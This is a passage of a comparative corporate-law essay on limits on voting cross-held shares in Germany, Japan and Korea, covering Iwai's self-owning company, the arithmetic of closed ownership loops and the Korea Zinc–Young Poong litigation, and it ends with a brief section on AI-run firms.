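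Defenders of a rule for pairs can make two replies to Adams. The first is that such a rule gives more legal certainty. A company can find out whether it and another company own more than a quarter of each other, and the duty to give notice helps it do so. In a ring, B might lose its votes in C because C bought shares in A, a purchase B could not prevent. The second reply is that, with investors as large as Allianz, many ordinary investments would form part of some ring, and suspending all their votes could leave important decisions to a small group of remaining shareholders. This is a good argument for requiring a substantial stake at every link, but it does not justify ignoring a ring of three 30% stakes, which disclosure rules for large holdings would usually reveal.

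The other reply is that a ring is a weaker alliance than a pair. In a pair, if B votes against A's managers, they can vote A's shares in B against B's managers. In the ring, A's managers have no votes in C, so they would have to persuade B to reward or punish it for them. That matters among strangers, but managers who know one another and sit on one another's boards can return a favor without a direct shareholding. Andres and colleagues describe large German companies as linked by people as well as by capital.

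Tax law did more than company law to loosen the German network. A reform passed in 2000 made companies' gains on selling shares in other companies tax-free starting in 2002, and banks and insurers sold many of their old stakes. The reform did not change the voting rules. Section 19 still applies only to pairs of companies, so independent companies linked in a ring of 30% stakes could vote all their shares today.

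## Japan's one-quarter rule and networks that stay below it

Japan also sets its threshold for mutual holdings at a quarter. A German company that crosses the threshold usually loses only the votes above a quarter, but a Japanese company can lose all its votes in the other company. Japanese companies therefore have a strong reason to keep each stake just below a quarter. The members of a group that does so can together own most or even all of each member without losing any votes.

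### The one-quarter rule

In Japanese Law Translation's English text of the *Companies Act* (2005), article 308(1) gives shareholders one vote per share, except to shareholders that the issuer may substantially control because it has "one quarter or more" of their votes, or for other reasons. The Act leaves the Ministry of Justice to specify which shareholders the exception covers. The ministry's enforcement ordinance, *会社法施行規則* (2006), does so in article 67, which relies on the one-quarter count and adds no separate test for other kinds of control.

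If A has a quarter or more of B's votes, B may not vote its shares in A. The rule applies regardless of the size of B's stake in A. Article 308(2) separately removes the votes on treasury shares.

The votes A's subsidiaries hold in B count together with A's own toward the one-quarter threshold, as Horiuchi (堀内, 2006) explains in *相互保有株式の議決権制限に係る省令改正*, a research note on the ordinance. If A has 15% of B's votes and A's subsidiary has 12%, the total is 27% and B loses its votes in A. The whole 12% counts, even if A owns only 60% of the subsidiary. Delaware's section 160(c) does not specify whether a partly owned subsidiary's whole holding counts.

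The ordinance does not combine a shareholder's holdings with those of its subsidiaries in the same way. Suppose A owns 30% of B, and B transfers its A shares to its own subsidiary, C. A and its subsidiaries hold no shares in C, so on a literal reading C may vote the A shares. A challenger would have to persuade a court that B was still the real shareholder.

Article 67 counts votes in B even if the same rule suspends them, so two companies that each own 60% of the other both lose their votes, as in Germany. It makes an exception when only the suspended shareholder could vote on a proposal. Without this exception, a company with only one shareholder might be unable to pass any resolution. But the exception also means that the rule can stop applying once the last outside shareholder has gone.

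The translation cited here includes amendments only up to a 2014 Act. A court needs the Japanese text in force on the date of the meeting.

### Which date counts

The ordinance originally gave no date for measuring A's stake in B, and the ministry added one in April 2006, just before the Companies Act took effect. As Horiuchi sets out the rules, the date of A's meeting counts if A has set no record date. If it has set one, the record date normally counts, with two exceptions:

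- If A or its subsidiary later acquires all the votes in B, through a share exchange for example, the date on which that deal takes effect counts.
- If A's stake crosses the one-quarter line in either direction, and A learns of this before it has settled the details of the meeting, the date on which A learns of it counts. A may set a later cutoff.

After the cutoff, A may take further changes into account but does not have to. Suppose A owns 30% of B on its record date, 31 March, and settles the details of its June meeting on 20 May. On 5 June it sells shares, reducing its stake to 20%. A's managers can count the sale and let B vote if B supports them, or ignore the sale and keep B's votes suspended if B opposes them.

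The managers can also choose whether new shares vote. Article 124 lets a company give votes to people who acquire shares after the record date, as long as this does not harm whoever held the same shares on that date. Newly issued shares had no earlier holder, so a board could issue shares to a friendly company in May and let it vote in June, subject to the rules on share issues. Anyone judging a disputed block needs the dates of A's trades and board decisions as well as the shareholder register.

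### The ban on acquiring a parent's shares

Article 135 separately forbids a subsidiary from acquiring its parent's shares. It makes exceptions for shares acquired with another company's entire business, or through a merger or company split, and the ministry may add others. The subsidiary must dispose of any parent shares it holds "at an appropriate time", which is much vaguer than Germany's one-year deadline.

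Japan's ban on subsidiaries buying their parent's shares began as an interpretation of the rule against a company buying its own shares. According to Hashimoto's *子会社による親会社の株式取得* (橋元, 1982), the prevailing view under the old Commercial Code was that a purchase by a wholly owned subsidiary counted as a purchase by the parent. Scholars disagreed about subsidiaries that the parent owned 80% or 90% of. The legislature then expressly banned such purchases by any subsidiary in which the parent held more than half of the shares. Hashimoto found that only two American states, California and Ohio, had a comparable express restriction.

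The present Act defines a subsidiary by control over its management, and a majority of the votes is only one way to have that control. This definition affects the one-quarter rule because the holdings of every subsidiary count toward the quarter. Horiuchi pointed out that the wider definition could lead to more suspended votes.

When a subsidiary lawfully receives its parent's shares in a merger, it may not be able to sell them for a while. The one-quarter rule usually prevents it from voting them in the meantime, since a parent nearly always has at least a quarter of its subsidiary's votes.

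### Three worked cases

Suppose A and B are Japanese companies, each supports the other's managers, and neither controls the other. Outside holders own the remaining shares. Everyone entitled to vote does so, and a simple majority decides. Challengers then need these shares of the outside votes:

| Holdings | Votes B may cast in A | Needed to win in A | Votes A may cast in B | Needed to win in B |
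| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A owns 30% of B, B owns 10% of A | 0 | More than 50% | 30 | More than 71.4% |
| 30% each way | 0 | More than 50% | 0 | More than 50% |
| 24% each way | 24 | More than 65.8% | 24 | More than 65.8% |

In the first case, the rule protects A's outside holders but does nothing for B's. It would also suspend B's votes if B opposed A's managers. A board that faces a hostile corporate shareholder could therefore silence it by buying a quarter of its votes. (Korea has a similar rule with a threshold of one-tenth, which makes this cheaper.)

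In the second case, outside holders have their full power in both companies, but a small sale can undo this in A. If A reduces its stake in B from 30% to 24%, B regains all 30 of its votes in A, and A's challengers again need more than 71.4% of the outside votes. A's managers gain this protection without losing any votes in B, because B's 30% stake in A bars A from voting its B shares both before and after the sale.

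A well-advised board would choose the third case. If two companies each reduce their stake in the other from 30% to 24%, each gives up a fifth of its investment, and its management gains 24% of the votes in the other's elections. But a share buyback can undo this. Treasury shares carry no votes, so if B buys back 4% of its shares, A's 24% becomes exactly a quarter of the remaining 96%, and B loses its votes in A.

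The law also excludes suspended votes from the quorum calculation. Article 309 requires holders of a majority of the votes that can be cast to be present, unless the company's articles provide otherwise. In the second case that means more than 35 of every 100 shares. Under article 297, holders of 3% of the votes can demand a meeting. Suspended votes are excluded here too, so 2.1% of A's shares would be enough. In a company whose shares trade freely, the holders must normally have held those shares for six months. If the directors do not call the meeting, the shareholders may do so with a court's permission.

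A shareholder who expects a dispute over B's votes and has held 1% of the votes for six months can also use article 306 to ask the court, before the meeting, to appoint an inspector. The inspector examines how the company calls the meeting and passes its resolutions, then reports to the court, which can order the directors to call another meeting.

### Iwai's self-owning company

Twenty companies can hold shares in one another and keep each holding below the one-quarter threshold, just as two can. Iwai (1999) used this possibility in *Persons, Things and Corporations* to argue that companies can become their own owners.

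His argument begins with a company's double role in law. The company is a person, because it owns its factories and signs contracts, and a thing, because shareholders own it. If one shareholder has most of the votes, the company is in practice merely that shareholder's property. If the company could own and vote a majority of its own shares, it would have no human owner above it.

Treasury shares generally do not vote, so Iwai considered two companies that each own a majority of the other's shares. But the laws of Japan, Germany and Delaware all prevent the two companies from voting both majority stakes.

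He noted that French law limited mutual holdings to 10% and that Japanese banks could own no more than 5% of another domestic company. But if twelve companies each own 5% of every other, each company is 55% owned by the other eleven. With fifty-two companies, holdings of 1% are enough for a majority. He concluded that it is practically impossible to stop companies from becoming their own owners if they want to.

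Others had discussed self-owning companies before Iwai. He mentions Meir Dan-Cohen, who called such a company "personless" and pictured the corporation as "a machine endowed with artificial intelligence". Iwai objected to "personless" because the company legally has an owner, itself. But he also stressed that a company can act only through human beings, so when outside shareholders lose control, its managers gain it.

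### The smallest groups

Iwai's arithmetic works for any limit. Suppose *n* companies each own a fraction *x* of every other member and nothing of themselves. Each company then has *n* − 1 holders inside the group, which together own

(*n* − 1)*x*

of its shares. Outside holders own the rest. The group has a majority of every member if (*n* − 1)*x* is more than one half, and it is a fully closed loop if (*n* − 1)*x* equals one.

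Under Japan's rule, companies with equal stakes in one another can vote those shares only if each stake, *x*, is less than a quarter. Three companies are too few for a majority, since the other two together own less than half of each. Four companies can hold a majority, since stakes of 20% give the group 60% of each company. For the group to own all of its members' shares, five companies would each need 25% of every other, and the rule applies at exactly a quarter. Six companies would each need only 20%.

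| Largest stake that keeps its votes | Smallest group with a majority of each member | Smallest fully closed group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, under a bare majority test | 3 companies, for example at 30% | 3 companies at 50% |
| Just under 25%, as in Japan | 4 companies, for example at 20% | 6 companies at 20% |
| 10% | 7 companies at 10% | 11 companies at 10% |
| 5% | 12 companies at 5% | 21 companies at 5% |
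| 1% | 52 companies at 1% | 101 companies at 1% |

Germany's rule applies only above 25%, so five companies that each held exactly 25% of each of the others would not trigger it. Under a bare majority test, such as Delaware's for corporate holders, three companies could each be owned half by each of the other two. No company would hold a majority of another, so the test would suspend no votes, even though there would be no outside shareholders. A challenger would have to rely on the wider reading in *Speiser*, under which shares can belong to an issuer that paid for them.

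A lower limit therefore means a group needs more companies, but no limit above zero makes such a group impossible. Registering more companies costs little, but funding them and keeping them allied is difficult.

### Holdings in one direction only

The table assumes that every company owns shares in every other. Groups can do better if no two companies own shares in each other, because Japan's rule has the same gap that critics found in Germany's test for pairs.

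Five companies can form a circle in which each owns half of each of the next two companies clockwise. Each company is then wholly owned by the two before it, so the group is fully closed with five companies instead of six. No shareholder has a majority of any company, and no two companies own each other's shares, so the one-quarter rule suspends no votes.

A 10% limit on mutual holdings achieves little by itself, because five companies could use the same arrangement to avoid it, where eleven would otherwise be needed. In France, however, the presumption of control above 40% could apply to them, since each has half the votes in two others and no other shareholder has more. Seven companies could avoid that presumption too if each owned a third of the next three.

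### The Sumitomo network

Japanese companies built large networks of small holdings in one another. Iwai reproduces a table of shareholdings in 1993 among twenty core companies of the Sumitomo group, which included a bank, a trading company, insurers and manufacturers. Most of them owned shares in most of the others. The group's combined stake in each company was less than half, ranging from 17.2% in Sumitomo Real Estate to 48.2% in Sumitomo Bakelite and Sumitomo Light Metals.

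No single holding in the table reaches one quarter. The largest was Sumitomo Metals' 23.3% stake in Sumitomo Light Metals, and Sumitomo Bank owned at most 5% of any member. The figures show that a large group could build a dense network from holdings that were each below one quarter. However, they leave out stakes held through subsidiaries, so they do not prove that every vote was valid.

The group's average stake in the nineteen members that had shares was about 29%. If everyone voted and the group stayed united, challengers at the average company would have needed about 71% of the outside votes. Many companies also had friendly shareholders outside such groups. In a 1993 survey of 586 public companies that Iwai cites, 84% said that "stable shareholders" held more than half of their shares. Stable shareholders were those the company expected to refuse a hostile bidder's offer, whether or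 not they belonged to an ownership loop.

Iwai credited this network with protecting managers from takeovers. Japan had three reported takeover bids between 1971 and 1990, while the United States had 1,032 between 1985 and 1990. The comparison is suggestive, but other differences between the two economies may also have mattered. Japanese companies have since sold many of these holdings, but Iwai (2025), in *What is a Business Corporation?*, still finds large differences between Japanese and Anglo-American companies in the purposes their managers pursue.

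Mutual ownership offers another way around the one-quarter rule. Sumitomo Life, a member of the Sumitomo network, owned up to 8.9% of other members, but as a mutual insurer it had no shares, so an issuer could not acquire a quarter of it by buying shares.

### When the law may treat the group as a single controller

The main legal threat to these networks comes from rules based on actual control. Under Article 3 of the Japanese ordinance, company A's votes in company B can be combined with those of holders who will probably vote as A wishes because of a close relationship or an agreement. If the total is more than half and there is some further sign of control, B may be A's subsidiary. For example, A's officers might fill most of B's board seats, or a contract might let A decide B's important policies.

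If companies A, B, C and D each own 24% of each of the other three, A owns only 24% of B, but A, C and D together own 72%. If A's officers also fill most of B's board seats, a court could find that A controls B. Article 135 would then bar B from acquiring more shares in A and require it to dispose of those it has.

That finding would also change the count for C and D. B's 24% of each would be added to A's own 24%, making 48%, well above the one-quarter line, so C and D would lose their votes in A. B could still vote its 24% of A until it sold those shares, because A and its subsidiaries would have less than a quarter of B. Outside holders, who could not have won before the finding, would have 28 votes against B's 24 and could win if nearly all of them agreed.

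The companies would reply that they are equals and none controls the others. C and D may vote with A because all four want to protect their managers, rather than because A tells them to. This defense is good if the four have separate boards and sometimes disagree, but much weaker if the same few people run all four, because it then hardly matters which company is formally in charge. A challenger should look for shared directors and officers, loans within the group and contracts that affect how the companies vote.

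Disclosure and takeover rules also cover cooperation between shareholders, at least in listed companies. In Japan, an investor with more than 5% of a listed company must report the holding, including the shares of anyone with whom it has agreed on how to vote. Many countries also require investors who act together to make a public offer once their combined stake passes a threshold, often around 30%. Groups built from stakes of 5% or less may avoid these rules if they have no agreement, and managers who know one another may not need one. For a group that wants to buy out every outside holder anyway, the duty to make an offer only affects cost.

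### What directors owe, and to whom

Iwai argues that managers are fiduciaries of the company itself, not agents of its shareholders, and that the law should not let anyone contract out of this duty. On this view, the directors of a company that owns itself still have legal duties and may not spend its money on shares merely to keep their jobs.

Iwai's view also gives directors a defense, because it allows a company that owns itself through its network to aim at its own survival and growth. They could say that a stable group of shareholders serves that aim by protecting skills and relationships that a takeover would destroy. A challenger would have to show that the purchase served the managers instead, which is difficult when both explanations fit the same facts.

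Article 120 of the Companies Act forbids a company to give anyone property benefits, at its own or its subsidiary's expense, in connection with the exercise of shareholders' rights. If a company gives a particular shareholder something for little or nothing in return, the law presumes that connection. The recipient must return the benefit, and directors who were involved may have to repay its value. An unusually cheap supply contract for a friendly shareholder could break this rule. An understanding that each company will support the other's managers probably would not, because a vote is not obviously a property benefit.

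Enforcement depends on outside shareholders, because only the consent of all shareholders can release directors from this liability. An outsider with a single share can therefore block a release. In a fully closed group, every shareholder is a member, so the members can release one another's directors.

### Paying for the loop and holding it together

A group must also pay the outside holders for their shares. Suppose six companies each have net assets of 100, and outsiders own them all. To buy out the outsiders, each company buys 20% of each of the other five. At book value this costs each company 100, equal to its entire net assets, which would then consist only of shares in the other five.

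Rules that limit purchases of a company's own shares may not stop companies from forming such a loop, because each company buys shares in others. But lenders would have good reason to object, and an established group would probably have to close the loop slowly out of profits. Four companies that want only 60% of each other would each spend 60 out of 100 and keep 40. Closing the loop costs much less while the companies are young and have little capital.

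The smallest groups also lose their majority if a single member defects. If one of four companies with 20% stakes votes with the outsiders, the managers' block in each of the other three falls from 60% to 40%. In Iwai's group of twelve companies, one defection leaves 50%, which is not a majority. A group needs extra members or larger stakes to survive a quarrel or a sale to a bidder.

In the closed group of six, each company has five holders with 20% each, so its managers need the support of three. Any four companies that vote together can protect their own managers and replace those of the other two. Outside shareholders therefore cannot remove managers in such a group, but the managers of the other companies can.

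## Korea's one-tenth rule and the Korea Zinc dispute

A Korean company can stop a hostile corporate shareholder from voting by buying just over a tenth of that shareholder's shares, whereas a Japanese company would have to buy a quarter of the shareholder's votes. The managers of Korea Zinc, the world's largest zinc smelter, used the Korean rule in 2025 to stop their largest shareholder from voting. Korean courts have since disagreed about whether this was lawful.

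### What article 369(3) covers

The rule is in article 369(3) of Korea's Commercial Act. If a parent and its subsidiary together hold more than 10% of another company, that company's shares in the parent carry no vote (Kim, Ku and Kim, 2025, in *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*). The rule also applies if the parent or the subsidiary holds more than 10% by itself.

As in Japan, the size of the other company's stake in the issuer does not matter. But the Korean threshold is based on issued shares rather than votes, so if the other company buys back some of its own shares, the issuer's percentage stays the same unless the other company cancels them.

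Korean companies have long used mutual holdings to collect friendly votes, and the rule gives outside shareholders a way to challenge those votes. Kim and colleagues cite JB Financial Group as an example. Align Partners, an activist fund, argued that the group had formed a reciprocal holding with a friendly shareholder through an investment partnership, and it obtained an injunction that stopped that shareholder from voting.

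In that case an outsider invoked the rule and the managers lost support. But article 369(3) applies to friendly and hostile shareholders alike, no matter which company created the mutual holding. A board can therefore have a subsidiary buy just over a tenth of a hostile corporate shareholder's shares and then refuse to count that shareholder's votes. A hostile company whose shares trade on an exchange cannot easily prevent the purchase.

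In early 2025, Young Poong, a listed Korean company, owned 25.4% of Korea Zinc. Its ally, the private equity firm MBK Partners, owned 15.57%, according to KED Global's *MBK's fight for Korea Zinc control drags on after court ruling* (2025). Together they owned about 41%. With Young Poong's voting rights suspended, MBK's stake would be about 21% of the shares that could still vote, ignoring any treasury shares.

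Taking 25 votes away from the challengers changes the margin by as much as giving the incumbents 25 more. Korea Zinc's board used company assets to block votes held by the challengers rather than to add votes of its own, and so got the kind of protection that *Ex parte Holmes* denied to directors.

A Delaware board could not do this so cheaply, because under section 160(c) it would have to take over its opponent first.

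### The January 2025 meeting

Young Poong and MBK agreed in September 2024 to seek control of Korea Zinc, whose chairman, Choi Yun-beom, resisted them. Korea Zinc held an extraordinary shareholder meeting on 23 January 2025. The day before, Sun Metals Corporation (SMC) acquired about 10.3% of Young Poong. KED Global reports that the stake had been Choi's.

SMC was an Australian company wholly owned by Sun Metals Holdings (SMH), itself an Australian company wholly owned by Korea Zinc. The purchase completed an ownership loop from Korea Zinc through its subsidiaries to Young Poong and back to Korea Zinc. At the meeting, Korea Zinc's management refused to count the votes from Young Poong's 25.4% stake.

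The shareholders who could still vote approved a limit on the number of directors and elected candidates whom Korea Zinc had recommended. If a board has no maximum size, a large shareholder can take it over by electing enough new directors to outnumber the existing ones. Changing a Korean company's articles takes two-thirds of the votes at the meeting, so the alliance could have blocked the limit with 41% of the votes but not with 21%.

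On 7 March, the Seoul Central District Court suspended most of the resolutions and stopped the newly elected directors from acting. The judges held that article 369(3) applies only if every company in the chain is a stock company under the Commercial Act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules "Yeongpung Voting Rights Restriction Unfair"*. Korean law governed the vote because Korea Zinc was the issuer, but the court still had to classify SMC, an Australian proprietary company (Pty Ltd). It found that SMC was more like a Korean limited company than a stock company.

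Only the resolution introducing cumulative voting survived. Cumulative voting later helped Choi by letting his side concentrate its votes on a few candidates and win seats with fewer votes than the alliance had.

The court did not decide whether article 369(3) covers foreign companies. Asia Business Daily noted that if Choi moved the Young Poong shares from SMC to SMH, which was a stock company, Korea Zinc might be able to suspend the votes again.

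### Both sides move their shares

Young Poong tried to break the loop on the day of the ruling by moving all 5,262,450 of its Korea Zinc shares into a new company, YPC, according to Asia Business Daily's *Blocking Loopholes in Mutual Shareholding Limits*. Korea Zinc's subsidiaries owned more than a tenth of Young Poong but none of YPC. On the court's reasoning, the rule should not have applied to YPC anyway, because it was a limited company.

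Five days later, sixteen days before the annual meeting, SMC transferred its Young Poong shares to SMH as a dividend in kind, distributing the shares themselves instead of cash. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Zinc Repeatedly Forms Cross-Shareholding Ahead of Regular General Meeting*, Korea Zinc argued that SMH was undoubtedly a stock company because it was a "Public Company Limited by Shares" under Australian law.

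The alliance asked the District Court to order Korea Zinc to let Young Poong vote. The same division that had ruled against Korea Zinc three weeks earlier refused on 27 March, the day before the meeting. It found that SMH held 190,226 Young Poong shares, or 10.33%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules in Favor of Korea Zinc*. Young Poong's transfer of its Korea Zinc shares to YPC did not change the outcome, because Young Poong was still the registered shareholder on the record date, 31 December 2024.

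At the meeting on 28 March, shareholders limited the board to 19 members. Korea Zinc had proposed 12 candidates and the alliance 17, but the limit left only eight seats to fill by cumulative voting.

SMH's stake was only about 6,000 shares above the threshold. If Young Poong had issued roughly 61,000 new shares to others, an increase of 3.3%, SMH's stake would have fallen to a tenth, and the rule requires more than a tenth. A stock dividend, in which a company gives its shareholders new shares, normally leaves everyone's percentage unchanged, but a shareholder that bought its shares after the record date receives none of the new ones, so its percentage falls.

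Some reports say that Young Poong used a stock dividend in this way just before the meeting, and that SMH bought more shares at the last minute to get back above 10%. But Asia Business Daily's *Court Dismisses Injunction to Suspend Korea Zinc AGM Resolutions* (2025), an account of the later appeal, reports that the Seoul High Court put SMH's holding at the time of the meeting at 190,226 shares, the same as the day before, which is inconsistent with a last-minute purchase. Young Poong's share register for 28 March would show whether SMH bought the shares.

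### One date for each holding

The result on 28 March depended on measuring the two holdings on different dates. Kim and colleagues explain that, under an earlier Supreme Court decision on mutual holdings that arise after the record date, courts measure the issuer's stake in the other company on the date of the meeting. In the Korea Zinc case, the District Court ruled that the other company's holding in the issuer is measured on the record date.

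| Holding | Date that counts | Position on that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korea Zinc's indirect stake in Young Poong | Meeting, 28 March 2025 | SMH held more than a tenth |
| Young Poong's stake in Korea Zinc | Record date, 31 December 2024 | Young Poong held 25.4% |

The two holdings existed together only from 22 January, when Korea Zinc's subsidiary SMC acquired its stake in Young Poong, until 7 March, when Young Poong moved its Korea Zinc shares to YPC. The loop was therefore not complete on 31 December or at the meeting on 28 March. This allowed Young Poong's lawyers to argue that the law was suspending votes because of a loop that did not exist when the meeting was held.

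The court's approach is still defensible if the two holdings are considered separately. The record date fixes who may vote, so Young Poong, not YPC, held the disputed votes. If a transfer after the record date could restore those votes, a company in a real mutual holding could transfer its shares to a subsidiary before every meeting and vote as usual. It is also reasonable to measure the issuer's stake on the meeting date, because the rule is meant to protect that meeting from distortion.

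Together, though, the two dates favor an incumbent board. Korea Zinc had 87 days after the record date to create the conditions for suspending Young Poong's votes. Young Poong could not protect its votes in that time by moving its own shares, so it would have had to reduce SMH's percentage or have the transfer set aside. A corporate shareholder that expects a fight is therefore better off moving its shares into a separate company before the record date.

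### Two Supreme Court decisions

Both injunction cases reached the Supreme Court in 2026. On 2 April it dismissed the alliance's final appeal over the March meeting, so the restriction through SMH stood. On 28 August it upheld the District Court's ruling that the restriction through SMC at the January meeting had been unlawful (Hur 2026, *Supreme Court Rules "KoreaZinc's Restriction on Youngpoong's Voting Rights Was Unlawful"*).

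| | Restriction through SMC | Restriction through SMH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholder meeting | 23 January 2025 | 28 March 2025 |
| Supreme Court decision | 28 August 2026 | 2 April 2026 |
| Australian legal form | Proprietary company | Public company limited by shares |
| Equivalent to a Korean stock company? | No | Yes |
| Result | Restriction unlawful | Restriction stood |

The decisions are consistent. In April, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that "subsidiary" in article 369(3) means only a Korean company. In a press release, Korea Zinc (2026) quotes the court as approving the view that SMH was "functionally equivalent to a joint-stock company". In August, the court accepted that SMC, with its closed structure, was neither the same as a stock company nor the form most similar to one. A foreign subsidiary's holding therefore counts only if the subsidiary's legal form is close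 enough to that of a Korean stock company.

It is harder to see why the subsidiary's legal form should matter. Korea Zinc owned all of both SMC and SMH, and the same Young Poong shares passed from one to the other. Either company could have let Korea Zinc's managers influence Young Poong. The best argument for the condition is that a statute removing votes should be read narrowly, so that shareholders know in advance when they will lose them. Here the condition did little for Young Poong, because Korea Zinc met it five days after the ruling by moving the shares up one level.

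The condition may also help the friendly shareholders whom the rule was meant to stop from voting. If an issuer owns more than a tenth of a friendly limited company, that company could argue that it may still vote because it is not a stock company. That argument might fail, since the court in the JB Financial injunction suspended the friendly votes even though the holding ran through an investment partnership.

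### Whether the board's motive matters

Choi's side and the alliance also disagree about whether a board may create a mutual holding to defend itself. In June 2025, the Seoul High Court accepted that it could. The court said a related provision, article 342-3, was meant to remove the possibility of mutual control and keep management stable, and it did not think Korea Zinc had abused its right to defend itself. Young Poong replied that it had been Korea Zinc's largest shareholder for more than 50 years and that Korea Zinc had distorted the law by creating the appearance of a mutual holding.

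These were preliminary proceedings. According to Young Poong, the High Court said it could hardly depart from the first decision without fully examining the evidence, which would have to wait for the main lawsuit. The District Court later ruled for Young Poong twice, both times after full proceedings.

The first judgment, on 10 July 2026, concerned the January meeting. The court ordered Park Ki-deok, Korea Zinc's chief executive, who had chaired the meeting, to pay Young Poong 100 million won (about US$70,000) for unlawfully restricting its votes. Yang (양, 2026), in *법원 "고려아연, 영풍 의결권 제한은 불법"*, calls it the first ruling on the merits about the restriction and civil liability for it. The sum is small compared with the value of controlling Korea Zinc, but having to pay it personally may make a chair more careful about refusing votes.

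On 12 November 2026, another division of the court annulled resolutions of the March 2025 meeting, including the 19-member limit and the election of directors. This judgment is more important because it concerned SMH, whose legal form had satisfied the Supreme Court. Baek (백, 2026) reports in *영풍·MBK, 고려아연 주총 결의 취소 소송 승소* that the court rejected the alliance's arguments about the statutory conditions, but ruled for the alliance because a company may not apply the rule to an existing shareholder in order to defend its managers' control.

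The court gave few reasons when it announced the judgment. The Korea Times' *Court rules Korea Zinc management misused company assets to block MBK-Young Poong* (2026) reports the alliance's later statement that the court had called the share transactions "the private use of company assets" and a clear breach of the directors' duty of loyalty. On this view, SMC used its money to buy Young Poong shares and then gave them to SMH for the benefit of Korea Zinc's managers.

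According to Lee's *법원 제동에 고려아연 즉각 항소* (이, 2026), Korea Zinc responds that a court should apply the rule objectively, looking at the law and the holdings rather than at why someone formed them. The company also says the judgment conflicts with earlier Supreme Court decisions, including the one in April.

Korea Zinc has a good point about practicality, because the chair of a shareholder meeting can quickly check percentages and legal forms but cannot hold a trial about motives. The court's stated ground is also problematic because incumbents benefit whenever the law suspends a hostile shareholder's votes. They could therefore be accused of defending their control whenever they applied the rule, even if the mutual holding was many years old.

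The alliance's argument is narrower and more persuasive. It depends on why the company bought the shares. A board that spends company money to win an election has a conflict of interest, whether or not the purchase meets the conditions of article 369(3). Chancellor Allen took a similar approach in *Speiser v. Baker*, treating the duty of loyalty as a separate check on a structure that might have complied with the statute. Without such a check, a board could use the rule against any listed company that bought a large stake.

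Even so, the judgment may be overturned on appeal. According to Korea Zinc, the Supreme Court in April found no legal error in how the lower court had dealt with abuse of rights, and accepted that there was too little evidence to show a breach of trust. The alliance will probably need evidence from the full proceedings that the court in the injunction case did not have, such as records of who decided on the purchase and what SMC expected to gain from it.

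Korean courts already consider a board's purpose when it issues new shares. On 13 November 2026, a day after Korea Zinc lost the case about the March meeting, the Seoul High Court upheld the company's 2023 sale of 1,045,430 new shares to HMG Global, an overseas affiliate of Hyundai Motor Group. Segye Ilbo's *하루 만에 반격 성공한 고려아연* (2026) reports that the court found a business purpose for the sale. Young Poong had argued that the real purpose was to strengthen the managers' control, and the shares did put Choi's side slightly ahead at the time. But Korea Zinc also received about 527 billion won and a partner in battery materials. It would be much harder to find a comparable business reason for having SMC buy shares in Young Poong the day before a contested meeting.

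### The Fair Trade Commission

Korea's competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, is separately examining whether Korea Zinc used overseas subsidiaries to get around the Fair Trade Act's restrictions on mutual and circular shareholdings. Hur reported at the end of August 2026 that the commission's staff had finished their report but that the full commission had yet to consider it.

The alliance says that the August decision about SMC should influence the commission. Korea Zinc replies that the decision concerned a company's legal form, not competition law. It adds that in April the Supreme Court approved a finding that a breach of the Fair Trade Act was unlikely. Korea Zinc is right about the August decision, since a subsidiary can fall outside article 369(3) because of its legal form and still be a means of avoiding a different statute. Its argument from the April ruling is weaker,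 because the finding was made in an injunction case and the commission can investigate the facts itself.

### Why the directors are still in office

The Supreme Court's August decision concerned only the January meeting, so it did not remove Korea Zinc's board. The company says its present management dates from the March meeting. The attempt to suspend the March resolutions had failed at all three levels of court, and the judgment annulling them is under appeal.

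Choi's side has also won later votes. At the annual meeting in March 2026, shareholders re-elected Choi, and his side kept nine of the 14 board seats. The Korea Herald's *Korea Zinc chair secures board control in proxy battle victory* reports that the alliance held about 41.1% of the shares and Choi's side 37.9%, and that observers credited his success to cumulative voting. After an extraordinary meeting in September, his side had 12 seats and the alliance seven, according to The Korea Times' *Korea Zinc chairman's camp strengthens board control after winning audit committee seat* (2026). In that election, a different rule capped the votes of the largest shareholder and its related parties at 3%.

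To get a result before the appeal ends, the alliance asked the court in November 2026 to suspend six directors elected at the March 2025 meeting, according to *임기 만료 넉 달 앞두고…고려아연 이사 6명 직무정지 위기* (이데일리, 2026). *영풍·MBK, 고려아연 감사위원 4명 중 3명 직무정지 신청* (전, 2026) reports that three of the six sit on the four-member audit committee. If all six belong to Choi's side, which seems likely, their suspension would leave him with six working directors against the alliance's seven.

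Without such an order, a final judgment may come too late to matter much for these directors. The District Court annulled their election almost 20 months after the meeting, and their terms end about four months after the ruling. An appeal could easily take longer than four months. The limit of 19 directors has no expiry date, so a final judgment against it would still let the alliance add seats to the board.

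The terms of nine directors end at the annual meeting in March 2027. In *최윤범 경영권 방어 '중대 기로'* (이, 2026), Lee expects the votes of large investors such as the National Pension Service to be decisive. If YPC is the registered owner on the record date, it should be able to vote the 25.4%. Article 369(3) adds together the holdings of an issuer and its subsidiaries, but as the courts have applied it so far, it does not treat shares held by a hostile shareholder's subsidiary as that shareholder's own. To suspend those votes again, Korea Zinc would have to persuade a court to treat YPC's shares as Young Poong's and to disregard YPC's status as a limited company.

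## Whether the rules would stop AI-run firms from closing a loop

Article 369(3) and most other voting limits depend on who holds the shares and how many they hold, so they apply in the same way whether people or AI systems run the companies. In the Korea Zinc dispute, people decided which shares to buy and when to move them, but the article would still have applied if an AI system had made those decisions. Similarly, a 60%-owned Delaware corporation may not vote the shares it holds in its parent, and two Japanese companies that own 24% of each other may both vote, regardless of who or what manages them.

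In practice, AI might still make a large group of companies easier to hold together, and some types of company can be run by software with no human owner or manager.

### AI advice and AI control

A board that asks an AI system how to vote and then decides for itself is still in control, even if it nearly always takes the advice. A firm is AI-run once its directors let the system's choice take effect without deciding for themselves, even if they can still overrule it. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) discusses a more extreme case, the algorithmic entity, in which an algorithm makes all the decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify it.

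Public records don't show how many firms are AI-run in late 2026, so the number is hard to establish. Company registers list directors and sometimes shareholders, but not the software that makes a company's decisions. LoPucki found that American law did not require companies to disclose control by an algorithm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run.

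Reyes (2021) reported in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several American states had changed their business laws to accommodate firms that operate entirely through computer code. These laws do not show that many such firms exist, and the code may be far too simple to count as AI.

Human ownership is essential to the A-corp because it connects an AI system's actions to someone the law can identify. If A-corps could own one another in a fully closed loop, that connection would disappear.

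### What existing law would need

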